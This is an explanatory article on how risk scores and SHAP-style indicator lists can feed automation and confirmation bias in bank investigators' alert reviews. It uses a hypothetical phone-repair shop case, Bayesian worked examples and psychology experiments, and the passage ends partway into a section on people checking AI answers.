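# Confirmation bias and push-button decisions when investigators rely on explained risk indicators

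## Alerts, risk indicators and the decision to escalate

Banks, online merchants, police units and computer-security teams use software to pick out cases that may involve wrongdoing. An alert is a case that a rule or statistical model flags for human review. An investigator reads the alert and either closes it or escalates it. Escalating means passing the case to a more senior or more thorough review, or towards a report to the authorities. Many systems now show reasons with the alert, in the form of a risk score, which grades the whole case with a single number, and a list of risk indicators, or red flags. A risk indicator is one fact or pattern that counts as a sign of wrongdoing, such as a sudden rise in cash deposits.

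Investigators review alerts because the software is often wrong. Their review spares customers unfounded suspicion and spares the authorities worthless reports, but only if their judgement adds something to the model's output. When an alert comes with an explanation, a persuasive list of indicators may lead the investigator to decide the case before starting any inquiry. Banks' work against money laundering is a good setting in which to examine this concern because the steps from alert to official report are fairly standard.

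### One alert from rule to report

A hypothetical customer of a US bank owns a phone-repair shop. In nine days she deposits $9,400, $9,100 and $8,800 in cash, and within a day of each deposit she transfers most of the money to another account. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, US banks must generally report cash deposits above $10,000, and must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when they identify a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more. Some people split a large sum into deposits just under $10,000 to avoid the cash report, so the bank has a rule that triggers an alert when an account receives three cash deposits between $8,000 and $10,000 within ten days. The rule would flag a money launderer, but also a shopkeeper whose sales were unusually good for two weeks.

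Banks run many such rules at once. Gerlings and Constantiou (2022), in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, describe a European bank that checks its transactions against 70 to 100 of them. A random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, then rates how unusual the alerts from some of the simpler rules are, on a scale of 1 to 100. The bank tested two uses of this score. In one trial, the software closed the lowest-scoring alerts before any investigator saw them, which cut the investigators' workload by about 20%, and a dedicated team checked those closures. In the other, investigators decided every alert with the score in view. Suppose an investigator sees the phone-repair alert with a score of 81.

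The US Treasury bureau that receives SARs is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, or FinCEN. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020), a notice about the cost of paperwork, divides the work into six stages:

1. The bank maintains a monitoring system.
2. An investigator reviews each alert and decides whether it is a false positive or a potential risk event.
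3. For a potential risk event, the bank gathers more information and builds a case.
4. A reviewing level decides whether the case warrants a SAR.
5. If it does not, the bank documents that decision.
6. If it does, the bank writes and files the SAR.

Escalation in the phone-repair case is the step from stage 2 to stage 3. The case team may merge several alerts about one customer and look at records that the first investigator had no time to check. FinCEN estimated that considering whether a case merits a new SAR takes 20 minutes on average, and that documenting a decision not to file takes 25. It relaxed its approach to documentation in October 2025. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* reports that, under the new guidance, banks do not have to document decisions not to file, and that a short statement is usually enough when they do.

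Suppose, finally, that the shop owner is honest. She has begun selling refurbished phones at a weekend market, her sales records match the deposits, and the transfers go to a new wholesaler. An investigator who looks at the sales records closes the alert at stage 2. If the investigator doesn't look at them, the case team may find the explanation at stage 4, or may miss it too and file a SAR on her.

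### How many alerts are false

Banks and other institutions filed 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025, up from 4.7 million the year before and 4.3 million in fiscal 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The review doesn't include the number of alerts, so readers can't use it to calculate what share are false. In the 2020 notice, FinCEN said it lacked the detailed information to estimate the burden of the first three stages, including distinguishing true alerts from false ones.

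The most useful US figures on alerts come from the industry, and they are old. The study behind the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* dates from 2018, and the institute represents large banks with an interest in lighter rules. American Banker's *Is there a better way to fight money laundering* reports that the 19 banks surveyed produced 16 million alerts and 640,000 SARs in 2017, or four SARs for every hundred alerts. FinCEN cites another figure from the institute, based on 13 banks' estimates that they filed SARs on 42% of the alerts they had turned into cases. Together, the two rates suggest that investigators close about ninety of every hundred alerts at first review and turn about ten into cases, of which four end in a SAR. This estimate is rough because the rates come from different sets of banks.

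The 4% is also distorted in both directions. It is inflated because the survey counted fraud SARs but only money laundering alerts, and because some SARs begin without an alert. In Switzerland, internal transaction monitoring was a trigger for only 28.1% of reports in 2025, according to Bollwerk's *MROS Annual Report 2025*, a vendor's summary of official figures. But one SAR can cover several alerts, so the share of alerts that contributed to a report may be well above 4%.

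Papers on the subject usually skip these difficulties and state that over 90% of alerts are false. Gerlings and Constantiou give "over 90%" in one place and 95–98% in another, and credit both to a 2020 paper by Han and colleagues. Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, still write of rates above 90–95%, also citing an earlier work. Papers repeat the number without a new count. The 2017 survey is compatible with it, but found only that about 96 in 100 alerts did not end in a SAR. Nobody showed that those customers were innocent. A SAR does not show guilt either, and American Banker reports that law enforcement agencies followed up on only 4% of the SARs in the survey.

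We should expect even good software to produce mostly false alerts when the base rate, the share of cases that really are wrongdoing, is very low. In the synthetic data that Nahimana and Gaba use, about one transaction in a thousand is laundering. Among 100,000 such transactions, a model that caught 90% of laundering and wrongly flagged 1% of honest transactions would flag 90 criminal transactions and 999 honest ones. An investigator who took every alert at face value would therefore be wrong about 92% of them. Computer security has the same problem in a more extreme form. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite measurements from one large site where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

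### What the investigator sees

Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, interviewed staff of three banks and two supervisory authorities in the Netherlands. At one of the banks, investigators receive the most important features behind each flag together with the flagged transaction. The bank computes them with SHAP, a method of feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how far it pushed the score up or down. For the phone-repair shop, such a screen might look like this:

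| Risk score: 81 of 100 (average alert: 22) | Contribution |
|---|---|
| 3 cash deposits between $8,000 and $10,000 in 9 days | +27 |
| Cash received this month 3.4 times the six-month average | +15 |
| Most of each deposit sent on within 24 hours | +11 |
| Recipient account new this month | +7 |
| 2 of 3 deposits made after 6 p.m. | +3 |
| Account open for 6 years | −4 |

Some systems present the same information as a sentence. Nahimana and Gaba want every alert to be defensible by observable behaviour. Their example describes an account whose transaction rate rose sixfold within an hour before it paid seven new counterparties in thirty minutes. For the shop, the sentence might read, "The account received three cash deposits just under the reporting limit and sent each one on to a new recipient within a day."

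The contributions in the table start from the average score of 22 and add up to 81. SHAP, a method Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, calculates them by comparing the model's output with and without each fact, using values from other cases in place of the missing facts. A fact may add more points when combined with others, so its contribution can depend on the order in which the facts are added. In a smaller model that uses only the deposits and the quick transfers, the deposits alone raise the score from the average of 22 to 45, the transfers alone raise it to 28, and both together raise it to 63. The deposits therefore add 23 points if they come first and 35 if they come after the transfers. SHAP assigns them the average, 29. The same calculation gives the transfers 12, and the two contributions add up to the 41 points between 22 and 63. With six facts there are 720 possible orders to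 average over, and software for large models relies on shortcuts. LIME, an older method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, makes many slightly altered copies of the case, has the model score each one, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results.

All of this explains the score but doesn't establish whether the customer did anything wrong. A contribution of +27 means that the deposits raised this model's output by 27 points, not that there is a 27% chance of laundering. The table doesn't show whether the owner had an honest reason for the deposits, because her sales records from the market were not among the model's inputs.

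### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. An investigator with forty alerts to clear sees the 81 and escalates the shop owner's case without opening the account history. Ndichu and colleagues describe a similar habit in security teams, where analysts facing a long stream of worthless alerts skim by severity and rely too heavily on the tool's severity scores.

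Confirmation bias causes harm during the inquiry. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021), which discusses the investigation of the nurse Ben Geen, takes its definition from psychology: people unconsciously gather and weigh evidence selectively in favour of one hypothesis, and fail to gather or recognise evidence that might count against it. The paper says the bias can enter when investigators search for evidence, evaluate it or communicate it, and that a distortion at one stage can affect the next. It stresses that the people involved may have the best of intentions and not know it is happening. In the phone-repair case, this investigator does open the file. She spends twenty minutes listing the deposits, tracing the transfers and noting that the recipient is new, but she never asks what the shop sells or whether its sales have grown.

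A supervisor could use the system's logs to catch the investigator who escalated without opening the file, but the one who searched it only for evidence supporting the score would look diligent. A rule that investigators must open the file before deciding would therefore stop the first behaviour but do little about the second. The two biases can also combine, when an investigator accepts the score on trust and then reads the file in its favour.

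Investigators can check the indicators first without being biased. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) separates confirmation bias, which concerns a hypothesis the person already holds, from what psychologists call positive test strategy, in which the person is still testing a candidate hypothesis. An investigator who starts with the three deposits because they are the obvious place to look has done nothing wrong, as long as the sales records can still change her mind.

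### The expression "push-button"

In digital forensics, the examination of computers and phones for evidence, James and Gladyshev (2013) use the term "push-button forensics" in *Challenges with Automation in Digital Forensic Investigations*. They mean highly automated examination, in which a person can carry out even some complex tasks by knowing which button to press. Critics complained that experts would lose their knowledge and that investigations would become less thorough. Kovar, whom they cite, had used the term in 2009. He expected such tools to spread because vendors wanted customers who were not experts, clients wanted speed, and backlogs of evidence were growing. He thought the risks were real but manageable. James and Gladyshev also cite Casey, who warned in 2006 about inexperienced people relying on automated software without critically reviewing its results, though the passages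 they quote do not use the term.

James and Gladyshev argued that automation might still help an untrained examiner find evidence he would otherwise overlook. They cited a study in a British high-tech crime unit. Automated triage gave results comparable to manual examination in simple image cases, in a fraction of the time, but it often missed potential evidence in complicated ones.

It is unclear who first applied the expression to alerts that come with explanations, and its meaning is different there. The forensic critics mostly meant people who did not understand what the tool was doing. In alert review, the push-button risk is that a bank investigator, however well they understand money laundering, approves what the system flagged without an independent inquiry. The explanation can even hide the omission, because a case note copied from the six lines of the table reads like the result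 of an inquiry.

### The claim and its two links

People who worry about explained alerts claim that dense indicators and explanations cause over-trust, and that over-trust causes needless escalation. Either claim could be true without the other.

Explanations could plausibly lead to over-trust by confirming what the reader already believes. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) hypothesizes that people grow more confident when the top features in a SHAP explanation match their own idea of what matters. Its example is a recruiter who believes that a PhD predicts good work and feels surer about a candidate when the explanation credits the PhD. Similarly, an investigator who already regards cash deposits as the classic sign of laundering would feel surer about the score after seeing the table above. This prediction still needs testing, and an explanation could also reduce trust.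 If the largest contribution had come from deposits made after 6 p.m., a sensible investigator would have trusted the score less.

Over-trust in a model does not necessarily lead to needless escalation, because investigators can over-trust low scores as well as high ones. Gerlings and Constantiou warn that investigators who see a low score may put in little effort, and an investigator who over-trusts a low score closes cases that deserved a closer look. Escalations can also rise when investigators do not trust the model at all, since compliance staff have reasons to report defensively, as Baer (2017) told Congress on the banks' behalf. Counting escalations therefore cannot show whether over-trust causes needless ones. Researchers would also have to know which escalations were needless, and banks rarely learn what became of the SARs they filed. A cleaner test would give investigators cases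 whose correct answers the researchers already know, and vary only what the screen shows.

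## How a list of indicators can inflate suspicion

The investigator's screen shows the phone-repair shop's score of 81 with five indicators that raise it and one that lowers it. How suspicious the owner should look depends on how often honest customers in the same queue have the same indicators, and on how many separate facts the indicators represent. The screen does not show either, and investigators can easily misjudge them. The worked examples below use invented numbers to show by how much.

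### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

Suppose that 5% of the alerts in a bank's queue concern real launderers. Before the investigator reads anything, the odds that an alert is real are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. An indicator changes these prior odds by a factor called its likelihood ratio: the share of launderers who show the indicator, divided by the share of honest customers who show it. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then becomes a multiplication:

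odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If 40% of launderers and 20% of honest customers show an indicator, its likelihood ratio is 2. The indicator raises the odds that a customer is a launderer from 1:19 to 2:19, which is a probability of 2 in 21, or about 10%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. An indicator found in nearly every laundering case can therefore be worthless if it is also found in nearly every honest case.

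*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the same rule to model how people decide with the help of AI. The model multiplies three terms: the prior odds, the ratio for the facts of the case and the ratio for the AI's output. In this model, a rational person gives each term its normal weight, while a biased person raises one of them to a power. A power above 1 on the AI term represents anchoring, in which people stay too close to the machine's answer, and a power above 1 on the prior odds represents confirmation bias.

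### Comparing the customer with the wrong group

A training course might teach that 90% of launderers make cash deposits just under the reporting limit, while only 1% of all customers do. Because launderers are rare, this means they are about 90 times as likely as honest customers to make such deposits. The deposits would be a strong sign of laundering in a customer picked at random, but investigators review alerts that the bank's rules select partly because of these deposits. Most of the honest customers in the queue have therefore made them too. If 90% of real alerts and 80% of false ones show the indicator, the ratio inside the queue is 0.90 divided by 0.80, or 1.125.

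A count of cases gives the same result. Among 1,000 alerts, 50 are real and 950 are false. The deposits appear in 45 of the real alerts and 760 of the false ones, so 45 of the 805 alerts with these deposits are real. That is 5.6%, hardly more than the 5% the investigator started with. If she had multiplied the queue's odds by 90, she would have got 83%. That would count the deposits twice, because the 5% is already the rate among customers flagged for deposits like these.

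The true ratio is even lower for the owner of the phone-repair shop. Her alert came from a rule that looks for three deposits between $8,000 and $10,000, so every alert from that rule shows them, whether it is real or false. The ratio among those alerts is therefore exactly 1, and the top line of the explanation, which contributes +27, gives the investigator no reason to suspect her more than anyone else the rule flagged. The +27 is still correct as a SHAP value, because SHAP compared her with the average alert, and the bank's other rules produce many alerts without such deposits.

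To show ratios for its own queue, a bank would need to know which past alerts were real, and it rarely finds out. It could compare escalated alerts with closed ones, but those ratios would reflect what earlier investigators found suspicious. If the investigators had overrated the deposits, the ratio for deposits would be too high as well.

### Counting one fact several times

An investigator can multiply likelihood ratios only if the indicators are independent within each group. Among launderers, showing one indicator must not make another more or less likely, and the same must hold among honest customers. If an alert has six independent indicators, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, the combined ratio is 2⁶, or 64, and a 5% prior probability becomes 77%. If all six restate one fact, the investigator can multiply by 2 only once, and the probability becomes about 10%. The table gives some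 cases in between.

| Separate facts behind the six indicators | Combined ratio | Probability of laundering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10% |
| 2 | 4 | 17% |
| 3 | 8 | 30% |
| 4 | 16 | 46% |
| 6 | 64 | 77% |

Someone who counts six copies of one fact as six separate facts raises that fact's likelihood ratio to the power of 6, in the terms Rastogi and colleagues use.

Most real indicators overlap without being exact copies, so each new indicator should be given the ratio it has among customers who already show the earlier ones. The second line of the phone-repair explanation is that the month's cash was 3.4 times the usual amount. By itself, such a rise might have a ratio of 2. But three deposits of around $9,000 would push up the monthly total of almost any small shop. If 95% of launderers who make such deposits show the rise, and 90% of honest customers who make them do too, the second line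 adds a ratio of only 1.06. In the owner's case, two changes in her business account for five lines that raise her score. The weekend market explains the deposits, the extra cash and possibly the evening hours, and the new wholesaler explains the quick transfers and the new recipient.

Feature attribution does not solve this problem for the reader. SHAP contributions add up to the score, so nothing is counted twice in the total. But when the model uses two inputs that carry the same information, SHAP splits the credit between them, so the same fact appears on two lines and a reader who counts lines sees two reasons. Some designers group related inputs to avoid this. AML AI, Google's product for detecting money laundering at banks, reports contributions by "feature family", which Google Cloud's *Understand prediction outputs* describes as a collection of related features, such as those on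 rapid movement of funds or on unusual card payments. Grouping should remove the most obvious repetition, but money that arrives and quickly leaves by card could presumably still raise the contributions of both families.

The risk score also repeats evidence already in the case. Rastogi and colleagues assume in their model that people perceive the facts of the case and the AI's output independently, but in alert review the software calculates its output from those same facts. An investigator who finds the deposits suspicious and then feels confirmed by the score of 81 has counted the deposits twice. If the software weighs the facts better than she does, she may have good reason to let its score replace her own judgment, but she shouldn't add the score to her judgment as if it were independent evidence.

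### What an explanation can add

Google Cloud's *AML AI overview* states that the product uses only data that the bank provides. Its explanation therefore shows how the model weighted facts the bank already holds, and adds no new facts about the customer. An ideal investigator who had read the whole file and knew how much weight each item deserved as evidence would be equally suspicious before and after reading the explanation.

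Real investigators have not read the whole file, so explanations can help them in several ways. An account may contain thousands of transactions, and a line in the explanation that points to nine days in one month can show the investigator a fact in the file that she had not seen. Google Cloud's *Best practices for your investigation process* recommends showing investigators the feature families with the highest contributions for this purpose, so that investigations are shorter or more of them succeed. It also suggests using explanations when a customer triggers a second alert, to see whether the behaviour has changed enough to merit a new investigation. An explanation can also reveal a mistake by the model, such as giving heavy weight to a field that the investigator knows contains an error.

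To learn something new about the shop owner, the investigator has to look outside the model's inputs. Suppose 60% of launderers in the queue and 10% of honest customers have no sales records that match their deposits. Missing records have a likelihood ratio of 6 and raise a 5% probability of laundering to 24%. Matching records have a ratio of 0.40 divided by 0.90, or 0.44, and lower it to about 2%. One request for records can therefore move the odds further than six indicators that restate one fact, and can move them in either direction.

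### Screens that show only one side

A model's explanation normally includes facts that lower the risk score as well as facts that raise it, but investigators do not always see the ones that lower it. Google Cloud's best-practice page states from experience that these negative contributions "can be difficult for an investigator to use", and that some Google Cloud customers don't show them to investigators. The page doesn't report how many banks leave them out or how the difficulty was established.

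Google's example of an explanation shows how a list of indicators might inflate suspicion. A customer has contributions of 0.8 for rapid movement of funds, 0.4 for unusual card payments and −0.2 for unusual outgoing wire transfers. The accompanying advice is to start with the movement of funds, consider the card payments, and treat the wires as unlikely to need inspection. This is sensible for deciding where to look, but the −0.2 also counts in the customer's favour, and the advice doesn't use it in judging how suspicious the customer is. The −0.2 means only that the wire transfers lowered the model's score. It doesn't give an innocent explanation of anything, so an investigator can't write much about it in a case note.

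Hiding the negative lines makes little difference for the phone-repair shop. Its only negative line is the −4 for an account that has been open for six years, and without it the visible lines would add up to 85 instead of 81. The distortion is larger when a score combines large positive and negative contributions. Another customer might also score 81, from the average of 22, plus 100 points of raising contributions, minus 41 points of lowering ones. With the negative lines hidden, the visible lines would add up to 122, so this customer would look far more suspicious than the shop owner despite having the same score and more evidence in their favour.

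Investigators who know that the screen is one-sided could in principle allow for what is missing. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested whether people do. They gave students the background to six legal disputes, followed by the plaintiff's arguments, the defendant's arguments, both or neither. The arguments added no facts to the background, so they are a fair parallel to a list of contributions. Students who saw one side were told repeatedly that there was another. The students then predicted how many of 20 people who had read both sides had voted for the plaintiff. The average prediction was 12.3 after the plaintiff's arguments alone, 9.5 after the defendant's alone and 11.3 after both.

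The students also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. Those who had read one side gave slightly narrower ranges than those who had read both (10.4 votes against 11.1), so they were more confident with less information, but no more accurate. When videotaped speeches replaced the written arguments, the gap between the two one-sided groups grew from about 3 votes to about 5. The bias was greatest in disputes where both sides had strong arguments. If the same holds for alerts, a one-sided screen will mislead investigators most in close cases, where banks most need human judgement.

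In the last experiment, half the students first rated whether they expected the absent side's arguments to be weaker or stronger. Answering that question cut the gap from 7.1 votes to 2.7, even though on average they expected the absent arguments to be only slightly weaker. Brenner and colleagues concluded that people who see one side mostly fail to think about the other, rather than considering and dismissing it. This is the main psychological argument for two-sided explanations. However, the experiments used students predicting votes, and they had no file to open, as an investigator does.

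### Whether more indicators produce more confidence

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp ran the classic study of how the amount of information affects judgement. He gave 32 people, eight of them practising clinical psychologists, a young man's case history in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and estimated their chance of being right. Between the first instalment and the last, average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, but average accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%, where guessing would have given 20%.

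Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suggested that such overconfidence may arise because people rely more on evidence for their chosen answer than on evidence against it, either while searching their memory or later, when they review the evidence and decide how sure they are. In their experiments, confidence rose with the amount and strength of the evidence for the chosen answer. Writing down a reason against the answer brought confidence closer to accuracy, while writing down a reason for it did not.

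Oskamp's result seems to conflict with that of Brenner and colleagues, whose students became less confident when they saw more information. Brenner and colleagues reconcile the two by pointing out that Oskamp's later instalments generally agreed with the earlier ones, whereas their own second set of arguments contradicted the first. On this account, confidence depends mainly on how consistent the information is. Six indicators that all point to laundering would raise an investigator's confidence, and a seventh that pointed the other way might lower it. A seventh that weakly supported suspicion could also lower it. Rastogi and colleagues mention the "weak evidence effect", in which people who receive weak evidence for a conclusion lean towards the opposite one. For example, an investigator who reads that two deposits arrived after 6 p.m. may wonder whether there is any stronger evidence of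 laundering.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiments on the number of indicators in a model. In these experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. In the first, 998 people saw one of four versions of the model, which used either two or eight facts about the apartment and either showed or hid the weight given to each fact. Another 252 people had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about every apartment, and the versions gave the same predictions for almost all of them, so differences between the groups had to come from how the model was presented.

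The important test was a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, had the same result. The number of facts had no clear effect on whether people caught the error. In both experiments, people who used the model that displayed eight weights made the worst estimates on ordinary apartments. But this was because they departed further than the others did from the predictions of a model that was more accurate than they were. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found this pattern in analyses they had not planned in advance.

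These experiments support the claim that visible weights can distract people from an oddity in the case, which is narrower than the claim they are often cited for, that too much explanation causes over-trust. Two later experiments fit the narrower claim. When 1,000 new participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, those who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the error. In the final experiment, which used only the two-fact model, a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms also removed the difference. An investigator reading down the contributions might likewise miss something odd about the customer that is in plain view. But on ordinary cases, longer displays led people to follow the model less, which is the opposite of what people worried about push-button decisions would expect.

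Participants in the user study in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (2020) had mixed opinions about seeing more explanations. Of the 19 who named an advantage, 8 said that more explanations made them more certain of deciding correctly. Ten participants named the number of explanations as a possible drawback, and four thought that more explanations could add uncertainty without clear instructions.

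Later research has moved to written explanations from large language models, where the closest equivalent to a long list is a long text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) reports that longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. In a small interview study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), one participant said that the more explanation ChatGPT gave, the more they could rely on the answer. Participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT in nine of the 13 cases in which it was wrong, though the researchers did not design the study to give statistically significant results. Both studies concern answers to questions, and neither varied the number of separate reasons while holding everything else fixed, so they don't show whether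 ten indicators would persuade a bank's investigators more than three.

### Whether explanations raise belief at all

Other studies examine the effect of having an explanation of any length. Derek Koehler reviewed the early experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He found that people who were asked to explain why something might be true, or to imagine it, became more confident that it was true. He argued that the task leads them to assume the hypothesis temporarily and check how well it accounts for the evidence. In his account, this changes how they see the problem, how they weigh the evidence and what information they look for, which puts rival hypotheses at a disadvantage.

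In the studies Koehler reviewed, participants produced their own explanations, whereas an investigator who reads a list receives one. The nearest match is an investigator who writes up the indicators as a story of how the customer launders money. Tešić and Hahn state that research has consistently shown that receiving an explanation raises people's confidence in the event it explains. They also list simplicity as one feature that makes an explanation easier to believe. If that applies to alerts, one simple sentence about the phone-repair shop could persuade an investigator more than the full table, and cutting a list from ten indicators to three would not necessarily make it safer.

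In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants made predictions from census data or student records, with either an AI's prediction alone or its prediction and one of three kinds of explanation. They followed the AI more often when its prediction came with a neutrally worded explanation, but their accuracy did not change significantly. The effect was small, with the type of explanation accounting for about 3% of the variation in how often people followed the AI. An investigator affected in this way would agree with the software slightly more often and be right about as often as before. Professional fraud analysts have also grown more confident when given explanations.

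The form of an explanation may matter more than its presence. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested how tutors and members of the public responded to AI suggestions for tutoring decisions, some of them wrong. The suggestions came as a bare label, with written reasoning, with the relevant passage highlighted, or with both. Written reasoning made people more likely to follow wrong suggestions, while highlighting made no significant difference. Tutors followed wrong suggestions less often than the public overall, but the difference was not significant when written reasoning was the only addition. For the phone-repair shop, this suggests that highlighting the three deposits in the account history would be less risky than a paragraph arguing that they look like laundering. With highlighting, the investigator would also see the other transactions, including the payments to the new wholesaler.

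## How an investigation can come to confirm the alert

An investigator who doesn't take the score of 81 on trust will look for evidence in the phone-repair owner's file herself. This protects the owner only if the search could end with her closing the alert. In *Confirmation Bias*, a survey of the psychological research, Nickerson (1998) applied the term even to people who favour a hypothesis they are only considering. The alert gives the investigator such a hypothesis, so she can show the bias even if she has no opinion of the owner. Searching for evidence, weighing it and revising a finished account can each go wrong separately, and the experimental evidence is stronger for some of these failures than for others.

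### Searching where the indicators point

The best-known experiment on how people search for evidence is a number puzzle. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. He told them whether each set followed the rule, and asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. A typical student guessed "numbers that go up by two" and tried sets such as 8, 10, 12. Wason answered yes every time, because his rule was only that the numbers increase.

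Six students got the rule right the first time they announced one, and 22 got it wrong. The six had tried eight sets on average, compared with fewer than four for the others, and had tried many more sets that did not fit the ideas they had written down. Of the 22 who were wrong, 18 announced a rule that included the reason they had given for their first set.

An investigator who searches the previous year for more cash deposits just under $10,000 is like a student who tries 8, 10, 12. An honest owner whose shop had busy weeks would have made such deposits too, even though finding them feels like progress. A student could discover that "up by two" was wrong only by trying a set like 2, 4, 7, and the investigator likewise has to check something that would look different if the owner were honest.

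Investigators need not always look for signs of innocence. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) examined the positive test strategy, which means testing cases one expects to fit the hypothesis. They proved that it is usually the better way to find one's own mistakes when the thing one is looking for is rare and the hypothesis picks out about the right number of cases. The strategy failed for Wason's students because their rule lay entirely inside his, so every set that fitted theirs also fitted his.

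Suppose that 50 of a bank's 1,000 customers launder money, and an investigator suspects 50 customers because of their cash deposits. She is right about 40 of them, so she wrongly suspects 10 customers and misses 10 launderers among the other 950. If she checks a suspected customer, she has a 20% chance of finding a mistake, compared with about 1% if she checks one of the others. In general, when the suspected group is as large as the guilty group and the base rate is *p*, a check on a suspected customer is (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to expose a mistake as a check on an unsuspected one. With a base rate of 5%, that is 19 times. Reviewing alerts is a sensible form of positive testing, which means checking the cases one already suspects.

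This calculation is about which customers to examine, but Klayman and Ha's more general point also applies to the questions an investigator asks within one file. They distinguish looking where you expect a "no" from looking where you are most likely to be proved wrong. For example, asking whether money left the shop owner's account quickly does little to test the suspicion, since honest payments to a new wholesaler would look the same. Asking whether she lacks matching sales records tests it well, as the likelihood ratios for those records showed. An investigator can therefore look for signs of wrongdoing and still clear the customer, if those are signs that an honest customer would be unlikely to show.

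Klayman and Ha also describe a version of Wason's puzzle that people solved much more often. Instead of answering yes or no, Tweney and colleagues (1980) labelled the sets that followed the rule "DAX" and all the others "MED". Participants tried even fewer sets that they expected to fail. But they treated DAX and MED as two hypotheses and looked for examples of each, which led them to the answer. An investigator could do the same by naming the innocent explanation, for example "growing business", and checking for the evidence it predicts. Some designers build explanations that present arguments for both sides for a similar reason.

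### Weighing what turns up

If the investigator does find the owner's sales records from the weekend market, she still has to decide how much they count for. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper ran the classic experiment on this kind of judgment, which Guess and Coppock (2020) describe and repeat in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* The original participants were 48 Stanford students, half firmly for the death penalty and half firmly against it. Each read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't, and rated how well the researchers had done their work on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the pro-deterrence study an average of 1.5 and the other −1.6. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. Both groups also reported holding their original views more strongly after reading the same mixed evidence.

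That last result has not held up well. If it applied to alerts, a perfectly balanced file would make a suspicious investigator more suspicious. Guess and Coppock repeated the original experiment with 118 people and got the same pattern, so the data were not a fluke. But everyone in the original experiment had read the same mixture of evidence, and there was no control group to show how it had affected their opinions. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied the amount of evidence for and against, people moved towards the evidence they received, whichever side they had started on. They add that replications found no such polarisation when they measured opinions before and after, instead of asking people how far they had moved. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, are slightly less sceptical and call polarisation real but infrequent.

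The evidence for the lopsided ratings is stronger. Guess and Coppock found them again, and Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, showed how they can arise. In two experiments, people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs and tried harder to refute them, so they judged those arguments weaker. An investigator working on an alert might question whether the owner invented her market sales, but never ask whether the month's cash looks high only because the previous six months were unusually slow.

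Some of this extra scrutiny is justified, because the owner has an interest in producing reassuring records and a launderer would produce them too. But the investigator is biased if she would have accepted the same spreadsheet without question had it shown no market sales. Together, these experiments suggest that good evidence of innocence would still lower a suspicious investigator's estimate of guilt, though perhaps by less than it should.

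### Keeping a story after its evidence has gone

A belief can also outlast the evidence that produced it. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave some students a pair of case histories suggesting that people who take risks make better firefighters, and gave others a pair suggesting the opposite. Some students also wrote an explanation of why the connection might hold. The researchers then told many of the students that the cases were fictitious, but these students still believed in the connection to a considerable degree. The results suggested that forming an explanation was part of the reason. An explanation of why risk-takers cope better in a fire still seems sound after the case histories have been discredited.

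An investigator forms this kind of explanation when she writes a case note. Suppose she writes that the shop owner is keeping deposits below $10,000 to avoid the cash report and passing the money to an accomplice. A colleague discovers that the bank credited one of the three deposits to the wrong account. Without it, the rule would not have produced an alert. But the note still sounds plausible, and the investigator may now see two suspicious deposits and an accomplice where she would otherwise have seen two ordinary deposits and a supplier.

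The experiments in Koehler's review suggest the same thing, but in those experiments too, people produced the explanations themselves. An investigator who only reads an explanation written by software may be less attached to it. But she may also know less about which facts it depends on, and so fail to notice when one of them turns out to be wrong.

### Checking an answer one has already seen

These experiments used puzzles, political opinions and fictional firefighters. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people in a position closer to the investigator's, who had to decide whether to believe a machine's answer. The researchers wanted to know how well people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In both studies, participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. It answered 75% of the questions correctly.

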